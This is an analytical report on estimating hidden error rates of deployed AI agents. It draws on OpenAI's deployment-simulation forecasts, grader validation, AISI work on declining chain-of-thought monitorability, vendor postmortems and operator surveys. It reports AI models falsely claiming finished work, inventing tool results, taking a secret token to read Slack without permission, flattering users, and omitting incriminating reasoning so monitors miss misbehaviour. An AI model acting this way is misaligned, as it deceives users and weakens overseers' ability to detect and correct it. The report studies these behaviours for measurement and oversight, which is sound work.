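OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts for four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The forecasts covered 20 behaviours, from hateful content to false claims about tools. Most came within a factor of two to five of the rate in live traffic, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the live rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

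Six of the behaviours are close to what an operator would call a hidden error. The table gives their rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents as true what its reasoning marks as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Claims to have finished work it has not done | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
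| Misstates or invents tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator and presents this as a search | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16 | 12 | 8 |

A reply can be counted in more than one row, so the share of GPT-5.4's replies with at least one of these flags is between 0.32% and 1.08%. The 0.5% in the running example is within this range, but it is a share of runs rather than replies and includes honest mistakes.

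The rate for tool results tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new level to within 5% before the researchers had looked at any live results. The forecast for made-up facts (first row) was less accurate. Compared with GPT-5.2's live rate, it implied that made-up facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth.

The forecast was furthest off for the browser trick, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own live conversations again. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from its live rate had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about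 2.5.

Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one, and it did better on only 11 of the 20 behaviours. It was more useful for the 11 behaviours whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer on eight.

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts publicly and revised them after the release but before looking at the live results. They later corrected an error that had favoured their own method, having recorded GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. These steps make the comparison more credible than an ordinary company announcement, even though the same company made the forecasts and checked them.

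Live rates also varied from week to week under the same model, often by more than they changed between models. Changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation. An operator who compares one week before an update with one week after could easily mistake ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the update.

### How rare a behaviour the method can detect

OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A kind of misbehaviour that nobody has named yet must be more common than that to be detected. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new type with at least ten cases in the sample. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new types, which allows a 0.5% chance for each. To be 99.5% sure of including at least ten cases of a type, the sample must contain about 20 on average. In a sample of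 700,000, that is a rate of about one in 35,000 conversations.

The assumption that the audit notices every problem that occurs ten times is optimistic. The only evidence for it is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and a program can detect it in the tool calls. Ten wrong counts from ten differently misnamed filters would probably be much harder to recognise as one type of error.

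### The same grader before and after release

A forecast can match the rate measured in live traffic even when both are wrong. In the running example, the true rate is 0.5%, but the model grader flags 2.29% of runs. If an operator simulated next month's runs, graded them with that model, and used it again on the real runs a month later, both results could be 2.29%.

OpenAI's forecasts were compared with live traffic in a way that cannot reveal errors the grader misses in both simulated and live replies. GPT-5 Thinking graded both sets under the same instructions, so the comparison tests whether simulated replies resemble live ones. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, and they say these may be imperfect.

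Sampling error is small compared with the error the grader could introduce. In 700,000 replies, a rate of 322 per 100,000 means about 2,250 flags, which gives a margin of error of about 4% of that rate either way. But if the grader wrongly flagged 0.2% of good replies, about 200 of every 322 flags would be false, and a larger sample would not reveal this.

When the simulation showed more made-up facts for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, OpenAI suggested that the software that removes personal details from conversations might be producing false positives. Presumably, a reply can look invented when the detail it refers to has been removed. Operators who strip names and account numbers from logs before grading could create the same problem.

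The GPT-5.5 card has better evidence on a different grader, which looks for misbehaviour by coding agents and rates its severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Staff ran the grader ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that they had rated at level 3, and it recognised them 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, it gave a 3 or higher 69% of the time. The repeated runs don't make the sample larger than 21 transcripts, and even a perfect record on 21 would be compatible with missing 13% of such cases.

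OpenAI also tested how the grader handles misbehaviour that its instructions don't describe. Staff removed one category at a time from the instructions and had the grader regrade that category's examples. It still gave 95% of the level 3 cases at least a 2, but gave fewer than half of them a 3. At the time, people mainly reviewed cases graded 3 or above, so that review would have missed more than half of the level 3 cases in a category the instructions didn't cover. An operator could test its own grader the same way, by deleting one kind of error from the instructions and counting how many known examples the grader still flags.

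### Agents and other traffic outside the sample

The 1.3 million conversations exclude all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. They also exclude conversations with file attachments, temporary chats, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Companies that build their own agents on OpenAI models normally use the API, so the published rates leave out the traffic most relevant to them and don't show whether their agents would do better or worse.

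An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and databases, and an unreleased model can't safely repeat these on live systems. Using about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tool responses. A judge model saw the real and simulated continuations of each run and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

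OpenAI used this method for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Staff replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitor graded the results. OpenAI reports these shares of flagged tasks:

| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| 3 or above | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) |

In most of the severe cases, the agent acted without permission. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The result the user receives in such cases may still be entirely correct. Flags at levels 1 and 2 are closer to plausible errors, because they include agents that overstate their confidence or success. They are about 200 times as common as the severe ones. OpenAI has not published how many of them concern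 false claims of success, or how many a human reviewer would confirm.

Comparing rates in cards from different months can be misleading. In April, OpenAI reported a rate of 0.01% at level 3 for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Five months later, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than ten times as high. Sol may have been worse, but OpenAI had also increased the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11 and drawn new tasks.

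Models can also behave differently when the work is simulated. In 9.6% of the replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning contained signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. When OpenAI left out all tasks with such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, so suspicion expressed in its reasoning doesn't explain the difference.

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its employees use. According to the newsletter AINews, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 reviewed tens of millions of runs, and each of the most common kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, appeared in less than 1% of traffic. The monitor found every incident that employees had reported, as well as others they had not. The employees' reports are a useful check because they did not depend on the monitor, but incidents that both missed remain uncounted.

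Outsiders can't repeat these measurements without OpenAI's logs, so OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* The substitute was WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the resulting rates with those from live traffic.

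This worked fairly well for ordinary chat. In the version Williams and colleagues report, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. But on the six behaviours in the table of GPT-5.4's rates above, which Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as on the rest.

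A few extreme cases may account for much of the figure of 37, because it uses raw ratios, which become enormous when a behaviour almost never appears in one of the datasets. Sheahan and Carroll also give an average error of only 3.6-fold across all eight kinds of misalignment, six of which are the agent-like ones, so the two numbers can't come from the same calculation. Errors on those six were also significantly larger under a second measure that allows for small counts, probably because WildChat contains little agent work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

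Public conversations, or an operator's own logs from last year, are a poor guide to an agent with new tools, though they may be good enough for a chatbot that answers the same sort of questions.

Companies can't share private conversations with each other, but public data allows comparisons between them. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, a testing tool developed at Anthropic, the two rankings were almost identical. This is some evidence about which models behave better, but the results are not live error rates for any company. An OpenAI model was also grading OpenAI's products, although a second OpenAI grader, built on o3, hardly changed the order.

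The company still chooses what to measure and publish. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Outsiders can check the arithmetic, as above, but they can't regrade the replies without the conversations and the grading instructions.

### Sensitive conversations

Small changes in method matter most when the thing being counted is very rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages contained possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03% suggested heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.05% contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI was counting signs of distress, not wrong replies, but rare wrong replies are hard to count for the same reason.

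Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis, and a detector catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other messages, that adds about 100 false flags, for a total of 190. If rewording the detector's instructions makes it wrongly flag two in 10,000, the total rises to 290. The reported rate goes up by about half, even though the users' messages are the same and the detector still correctly leaves 99.98% of ordinary messages unflagged.

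OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop, and that detecting enough cases to be useful means accepting some false positives. The rates also depend on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, seven times the share of messages with such signs.

Estimates of improvement varied with the method too. After an update to GPT-5, OpenAI reported that unsatisfactory replies about mental health had fallen by 65% in live traffic. On a set of difficult test conversations, its automatic grader rated 92% of replies satisfactory, up from 27%, which means unsatisfactory ones fell by 89%. Clinicians, who often disagreed with each other about such replies, found 39% fewer unsatisfactory ones than with GPT-4o. All three figures show improvement, but they come from different conversations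 and graders, and the clinicians' comparison was with a different older model.

For rare misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations where it is more likely, much as Pinterest does with its risk scores.

### When the reasoning no longer reveals the error

Several of OpenAI's rates depend on reading the model's reasoning. The grader counts a made-up fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was untrue. If a later model invents facts just as often but its reasoning reveals this knowledge half as often, the measured rate falls by half without any real improvement.

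The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reported that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

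In one of the tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving a particular topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

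OpenAI researchers expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), they find that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, while reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it writes.

Minor flags fell from 19.46% for Sol to 13.62% for Astra, but the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the replayed coding tasks by judging the reasoning, and it also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Suppose the monitor had no false positives and caught 84% of Sol's minor misbehaviour, the sensitivity OpenAI once measured for its deception monitor. If it caught 59% of Astra's, the whole drop would appear even if both models misbehaved equally often. At least part of the improvement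 is probably real, because Astra also did better in tests that graded its actions. Missing evidence in the reasoning matters less for detecting severe misbehaviour, because a deleted file or a stolen token is visible in the tool calls.

Most outside operators never see a model's full reasoning, so losing access to it would affect them less. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from their grader, its average error on misalignment rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but its error on replies that conceal uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader can check a claim of finished work against the tool calls, but it can hardly detect a model's doubts from a confident sentence.

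If an operator's grader reads the agent's reasoning, the operator should measure the grader's sensitivity again for each new model, using errors that experts have confirmed from the records or from outside sources. Experts who also relied on the reasoning would miss the same errors as the grader, and its sensitivity would appear unchanged.

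## Close readings of single agents and reports of errors found late

A few organisations have published details of how particular errors got past an operator's checks and how long they then went unnoticed, which OpenAI's rates show little about. Some read one agent's logs closely, and others reconstructed a fault after users complained.

### An ordering agent that passed every check

*Catching One in Five* is a study by Lumivate of its own agent, which takes food and drink orders. The version tested serves a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. It searches the menu, fills a cart and should place an order only after the customer confirms it. A program, not real customers, produced the conversations by combining scenarios, such as a cancellation or a large group order, with five to nine customer messages.

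Each conversation went through two automatic checks. A model grader gave pass or fail marks for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate gate then determined whether the conversation passed overall.

In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate passed all 100. An analyst who read the messages and tool calls confirmed 23 distinct defects. The share of conversations with a defect could be higher or lower than 23%, because one conversation can contain several defects and the same defect can appear in several conversations.

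The paper reports that the gate caught two of nine recurring patterns in a batch of 31 conversations, or 22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%. But the conversations' numbering places them among the 100 that the gate passed, so the two catches presumably came from the grader's own record of low scores.

The gate missed the defects because nobody had connected it to the grader. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule. Across 220 conversations, the grader wrote a bug note on 125 and the gate failed none. In an earlier set of 381, the gate failed 121 conversations, all because the agent had not replied, and passed another 144 on which the grader had written notes. The gate caught none of 23 defects, and the paper calculates from this that it might catch up to 14% of such defects. That interval means little, because the gate does not use the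 grader's scores. An operator also cannot estimate the true number of errors by adjusting the gate's count when that count is zero.

The grader's scoring form also lost information. Of the 125 notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or the confirmation step. The form had no category for either, and the grader scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. A manager looking at those scores would have concluded that the agent's tone needed work. In one scenario, also scored under brand voice, the customer mentions a dairy allergy halfway through and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A careful agent would first check the cart for dairy.

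### Failing to detect an error and failing to record it

*Catching One in Five* concludes that the grader usually detected the defects, but the form and the gate then discarded its findings. If so, the problem is easy to fix by adding the missing categories and connecting the scores to the gate.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 125 notes were right. The two annotators who independently read 80 of the agent's conversations found a defect in 16 (20%), whereas the grader wrote notes on 57% of its 220. If defects were equally common in both sets, at least 81 of the 125 notes were on conversations in which neither annotator would have found anything wrong. Connecting the notes to the gate would then have failed more than half of all conversations, most of them good. The study does show that a grader's observations can be lost before anyone sees them.

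To find out why a grader's reports miss errors, an operator can search the grader's raw notes for errors that experts have confirmed. If a note describes the error, the operator needs to fix the form or the gate. If no note does, the grader needs better evidence, such as the contents of the cart before and after each message. The paper predicts that new categories alone would recover few of the errors that a reader can spot only by comparing several messages, but nobody has tested this yet. In one such case, a customer asks two questions about caffeine and then says "just confirm my order", meaning an order from several messages back.

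Close reading also produces false alarms. In a third batch, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second reviewer, told to refute them, confirmed 85 and rejected 22. The paper calls this review "human-in-the-loop", so some of the reviewers may have been models.

All the figures come from one agent for one brand, and a single analyst identified the 23 defects. The computer-generated conversations were weighted towards orders with many changes, where memory errors are more likely than in an ordinary coffee order. Lumivate's staff also studied their own product, although the results were unfavourable to it.

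### Eight weeks with a personal assistant

The ordering study doesn't report how long any defect had been there. Wu recorded how long defects had been present in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as news digests, and sent the results to its owner by chat. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 automatic checks of its own rules. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something went wrong in live use while every automatic indicator looked normal, and classified them by how the error escaped notice.

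| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected behaviour of the computer or platform | 1 | A text tool stopped at a malformed character and disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong assumption in the code | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Error message lost or stripped of its cause | 5 | The owner saw only "Bad Gateway" for two days when a free quota had run out |
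| Plausible text built on an error or unlabelled data | 4 | The assistant mistook an old system alert for part of the chat and told the owner to change a security setting |
| Forgotten step, or a diagnostic tool that could not see the fault | 8 | A backup failed for 60 days because the operating system denied access |

Only some of these are plausible errors. A digest that never arrives, for example, doesn't look right to its reader. The four incidents in the fourth row are the best examples of plausible errors. In one, the assistant saw a list of research papers relevant to the owner's project, inferred that the project must have been released, and announced a version number that existed only in internal notes.

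Wu reports that failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, though the paper also describes a nine-hour outage. In the 13-hour case, the assistant saved notes in a file that the software reserved for control signals. This made the model answer every message with a code word, which the software deleted, so the owner received no replies.

The backup failure lasted 60 days partly because the same access restriction blocked both the backup and the diagnostic tools. The tools returned nothing, and the software recorded this as normal. A model grader that cannot open a booking record could fail in the same way. It should then return "could not check", because an operator who counts such cases as passes will underestimate the error rate.

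A person reading the output found about 70% of the failures, for example because a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. Software tests found almost none, partly because Wu left out faults that the tests had caught. A separate review of the first 15 incidents is more informative. The automatic checks in place before each incident would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. In 13 of the incidents, the checks Wu added afterwards would block at least half of the problem if it recurred. In 12 of the 15, the fault concerned something that no check had covered.

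For months, 67 of the checks ran no code and passed automatically. Wu discovered this by deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught. A similar test would have exposed Lumivate's disconnected gate, by running a conversation with a known defect through the whole system and checking whether it failed.

Wu sorted the incidents with Claude, which had helped build the assistant and drafted the paper, and nobody independent checked their sorting. The 70% also depends on Wu being an unusually attentive reader, who set aside half an hour a week just to look at the assistant's output. Few customers of a booking agent would do that.

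### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Faults in the systems that run a model can affect every agent built on it. In August 2025, three such faults overlapped at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives the dates of the faults and the shares of usage they affected, which is rare.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), it reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Users whose request went to the wrong server tended to be sent there again. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message. Fewer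 than 0.0004% of requests to the same model through Google's cloud service were affected.

The other two faults began around 25 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. The other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word.

Anthropic began receiving complaints in early August but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It began to investigate in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent, and corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. The character fault lasted eight days. The third fault lasted about ten days on the Haiku 3.5 model and about 18 on Opus 3. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

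Anthropic says its evaluations weren't sensitive enough to catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes a test task. It also says privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they had few examples to study. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints seem contradictory. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

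The published shares measure exposure to a fault rather than wrong answers, and many misrouted requests may have received good replies. Suppose a similar fault hit 16% of the runs in the running example and doubled their chance of an error, from 0.5% to 1%. The overall error rate would rise only to 0.58%. With 1,000 random logs, the standard error is 0.22 points, so the operator would almost certainly miss the change. The operator would have a better chance of detecting it by comparing runs across servers, but only if the logs recorded which server handled each run.

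### Later faults at Anthropic and OpenAI

The next spring, Claude Code users again complained that the agent had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster, and reversed this on 7 April after users objected. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. The agent kept working but gradually forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, the company told the agent to keep its messages short, which made its code worse, and withdrew the instruction four days later.

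Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations after the 2025 faults, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the newly reported problems. Anthropic says the reasoning bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of test. An unrelated display change also hid it from employees in most sessions. Several weeks of testing had found nothing wrong with the instruction to be brief, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions any of the three changes affected.

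OpenAI had a similar experience with Codex. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), Tibo and the Codex team report that complaints increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025, although the company's main metrics and its own use showed nothing unusual. By 31 October, the team had found several small causes but no single large one. It published a frequency for only one of them, a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. A new feedback command let engineers trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had handled the conversation. The team also checked whether users served by some kinds of hardware were less likely to return, and the findings supported test results suggesting that some older machines performed slightly worse.

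User feedback can also be misleading. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI recognised the problem within three days and began to restore the old version on the fourth. It believes that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the flattery. Relying on complaints to find errors has the same weakness, because customers are unlikely to complain about a wrong result that pleases them.

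### How the errors came to light

| Case | How it came to light | How long it lasted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering agent, 23 defects | Analyst read every conversation | Not reported | Not reported |
| Personal assistant, 22 incidents | About 70% by a person reading the output | 13 hours to 60 days, by Wu's summary | Not reported |
| Personal assistant, 67 empty checks | Deliberately planted fault | Months | Not applicable |
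| GPT-4o, flattery (2025) | User feedback and internal monitoring | About 5 days | Not reported |
| Claude, misrouted requests (2025) | User reports | 30 days | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Claude, stray characters (2025) | User reports | Up to 8 days | Not reported |
| Claude, discarded words (2025) | User reports | About 10 to 18 days | Not reported |
| Codex, language switching (2025) | User reports | Not reported | Under 0.25% of sessions |
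| Claude Code, less reasoning (2026) | User reports | 34 days | Not reported |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning (2026) | User reports | 15 days | Not reported |
| Claude Code, brief messages (2026) | Broader tests, after users complained | 4 days | Not reported |

The companies' durations run from the start of a fault to its correction, because the postmortems rarely record when somebody first recognised it. For the personal assistant, Wu found that discovering a silent failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it. None of the company faults in the table was discovered through a mismatch with another system's records, although an operator might expect to discover a wrong refund or an unsaved booking that way. Discovery can also depend on chance. In 2026, Anthropic discovered a seven-month-old incident from its model testing only because it was gathering transcripts to share with an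 outside evaluator.

### Why cases don't add up to a rate

To estimate an error rate from known cases, an operator needs to know the number of runs and the share of errors that somebody noticed. Case reports usually give neither. In July 2026, Simon Willison (2026) quoted a statement from OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux about "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Sottiaux said the usual cause was a mistake in setting up a temporary folder when the agent had full access to the computer. But a handful of reports could come from a thousand such sessions or from ten million. Even deleted files may go unreported, and users are much less likely to report a wrong number that they believe.

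*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 runs by seven kinds of agent, a rate of 16.5%. The runs came from two collections of security-related tasks, so this rate is weak evidence of how often an agent doing other work, such as booking hotels, fails silently.

Case records also make errors look shorter-lived than they are. Wu's assistant had been running for about three months when the study ended, so the record could not include an error that went unnoticed for four months. Shorter-lived errors are also more likely to be recorded. Suppose errors begin at a steady rate over a 90-day record. An error that takes ten days to discover is included if it begins in the first 80 days, but one that takes 60 days is included only if it begins in the first 30. The ten-day error is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be included as the 60-day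 error.

A fault is also easier to notice when it affects many people at once. Anthropic began its 2025 investigation when complaints became more frequent, and the fault might have lasted much longer if it had stayed at 0.8% of requests. If the 5,000 wrong runs in the running example had 5,000 unrelated causes, they might never lead to an incident report.

Users appear so often in the table partly because of what companies publish. A company has more reason to explain a fault in public after weeks of complaints than after its own staff have quietly fixed one. The table therefore can't show what share of all faults users discover.

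A case becomes more useful for measurement once its mechanism is known, because the operator can search old logs for the same pattern. In the running example, a fault that hit 0.8% of runs for 24 days would have affected about 6,400 runs. Suppose experts read 300 of these at random and find 12 wrong, or 4%. About 256 of the affected runs would then be wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 130 to 440, compared with the 32 expected at the usual rate of 0.5%. This works only if the operator still has the logs. An operator that deletes logs after 30 days could not count all the runs affected by a fault that lasted 34 days, as Claude Code's reduced reasoning did.

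## Surveys and complaint records: do operators underestimate their error rates?

Surveys suggest that many companies running AI agents have not tried to estimate how often their agents are wrong. The common claim that operators underestimate their error rates doesn't apply to these companies, because they have no estimate.

### What operators say they measure

Splunk, a Cisco subsidiary that sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering across ten countries. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 56% of them can't measure the quality of their agents' output. *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (Gibson, 2026) describes these respondents more loosely as "unable to measure AI workload metrics like LLM response quality". Someone who tracks answer quality but lacks some other metric might also have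 agreed with that.

In the same survey, 85% said it was important to see when a model invents an answer, and 58% said they were effective at it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% said both that they can't measure such metrics and that they are effective at spotting invented answers. Both could be true, because a team may catch invented answers one at a time without working out what share of all answers are invented. But the 58% were rating themselves. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, adds that 38% said their organisation had not clearly decided who is responsible for monitoring AI. The figures deserve some caution because Splunk sells a remedy for the problem its survey describes.

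VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed 140 of its readers and panel members in August 2026. Among those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% allow some changes to live systems based on automated evaluations alone, and another 24% are building towards this within a year. Together they make up 56%, compared with 75% in July. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, notes that the two surveys reached separate, self-selected groups, and that more of the August respondents had the final say over AI purchases. The share also fell among those decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%. Even a random sample of about 118 agent deployers, the number in the August survey, would have had a margin of error of nine points.

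VentureBeat asked about permission to change live systems. The answers show how much some operators trust automatic checks, but not whether they know how often their agents are wrong. An operator that also uses those checks to count errors won't count any that the checks miss.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the oldest and most detailed of the three surveys. From late July to late October 2025, it collected responses from 306 people who build agents, recruited through events, an online course and professional networks. Of these, 86 had an agent in live or pilot use, and 31 answered the question about how they evaluate it. Among the 31, 74% had people check the output, 52% used model graders and 42% used fixed rules. With so few answers, the 95% interval for the 74% runs from about 57% to 86%. The funders included Google, Amazon and IBM, and some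 of the researchers work at IBM.

Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams. Fifteen had no test tasks with known answers and relied on user feedback, version comparisons and monitoring of the live system. At least two teams had a model grader score its confidence in each result, then had experts review the low-confidence results and a random sample of the rest. Those teams can get a valid error rate from these existing reviews if they weight the findings according to each result's chance of selection.

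These surveys didn't measure error rates, so they can't show whether operators underestimate them. They do suggest that many operators depend on someone noticing and reporting problems.

### Why wrong results draw few complaints

Before an error appears in a complaint record, the user has to notice it, realise that the agent caused it and think it worth reporting, and then staff have to record it as an agent error. Users probably never notice most plausible errors. Other errors are discovered too late to be counted in the month they happened. Pan and colleagues interviewed one team whose agent helps clinicians get insurance approvals. The team learns of mistakes only through later financial losses or delays for patients.

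Suppose that in the running example one in five users notices a wrong result, one in four of those complains, and staff record half of the complaints correctly. The 5,000 wrong runs then produce 125 recorded complaints. An operator that divides those complaints by the total of a million runs gets an error rate of 0.0125%, one-fortieth of the true rate of 0.5%.

A count of unchecked complaints can be too high as well as too low, because people also complain about correct results, such as a refund that the agent was right to refuse. If staff record such complaints as agent errors for one in 1,000 correct runs, that adds 995 complaints to the count, and almost nine in ten recorded complaints are about correct runs. At six in 1,000, the complaint rate would be higher than the true error rate.

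*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) reports both complaints and human reviews for a live agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings made between March and August 2026. After adjusting for differences between reviewers and smoothing sampling noise, Zhang and Esposito estimated that 2.5% to 6.3% of interviews had a critical failure, depending on the month. From May to September, candidates filed an average of 46 interview-related support tickets a day. The agent was conducting roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week, so candidates filed tickets for only 0.35% to 1.0% of interviews.

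Even if each of those tickets concerned a different critical failure, candidates reported between 6% and 40% of the failures. The true share could be outside that range. Candidates also filed 312 tickets a day under "technical issues", and some of those may have been about the interviewing agent. Counting all of them would raise the ticket rate to between 2.8% and 7.8%, about as high as the failure rate reviewers found. A fault in the recording system may also have made some interviews look broken to reviewers when candidates had noticed nothing.

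About 73% of the critical failures were problems synchronising sound and picture, which a candidate can see and hear. A user who receives a wrong count or an unsaved booking sees much less reason to complain. People therefore probably report plausible errors less often than these failures, although micro1's data can't show how much less often.

Complaints are also an uncertain guide to whether an agent is improving, because a shift towards users who complain less could look like an improvement. Interview tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month, which agrees with the reviewers' finding that the agent was getting better. But the share of applicants who were referred also fell, from 79% for jobs posted in April to 44% for jobs posted in August, and Zhang and Esposito think people with no colleague at the firm may be more willing to complain. If so, this change would have raised the ticket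 rate, which makes the decline more convincing.

Some users have a reason to keep quiet. Dobi and colleagues point out that people don't report content they were looking for, which may be one reason user reports at Pinterest track measured violations only weakly. A customer who receives too large a refund also has a reason not to report it.

### How far the hospital figures apply

Hospitals have relied on incident reports for much longer than AI operators have, and US government inspectors have checked how complete those reports are. The inspectors took a nationally representative sample of patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Their earlier review, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), had found that 13.5% of Medicare patients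 suffered an adverse event in hospital. They then asked the hospitals for any incident reports about the harm they had identified.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that the hospitals' systems had captured only about 14% of the harm events. Administrators said staff had not considered 61% of the events reportable. Staff commonly reported events like the remaining 25% but had not reported these.

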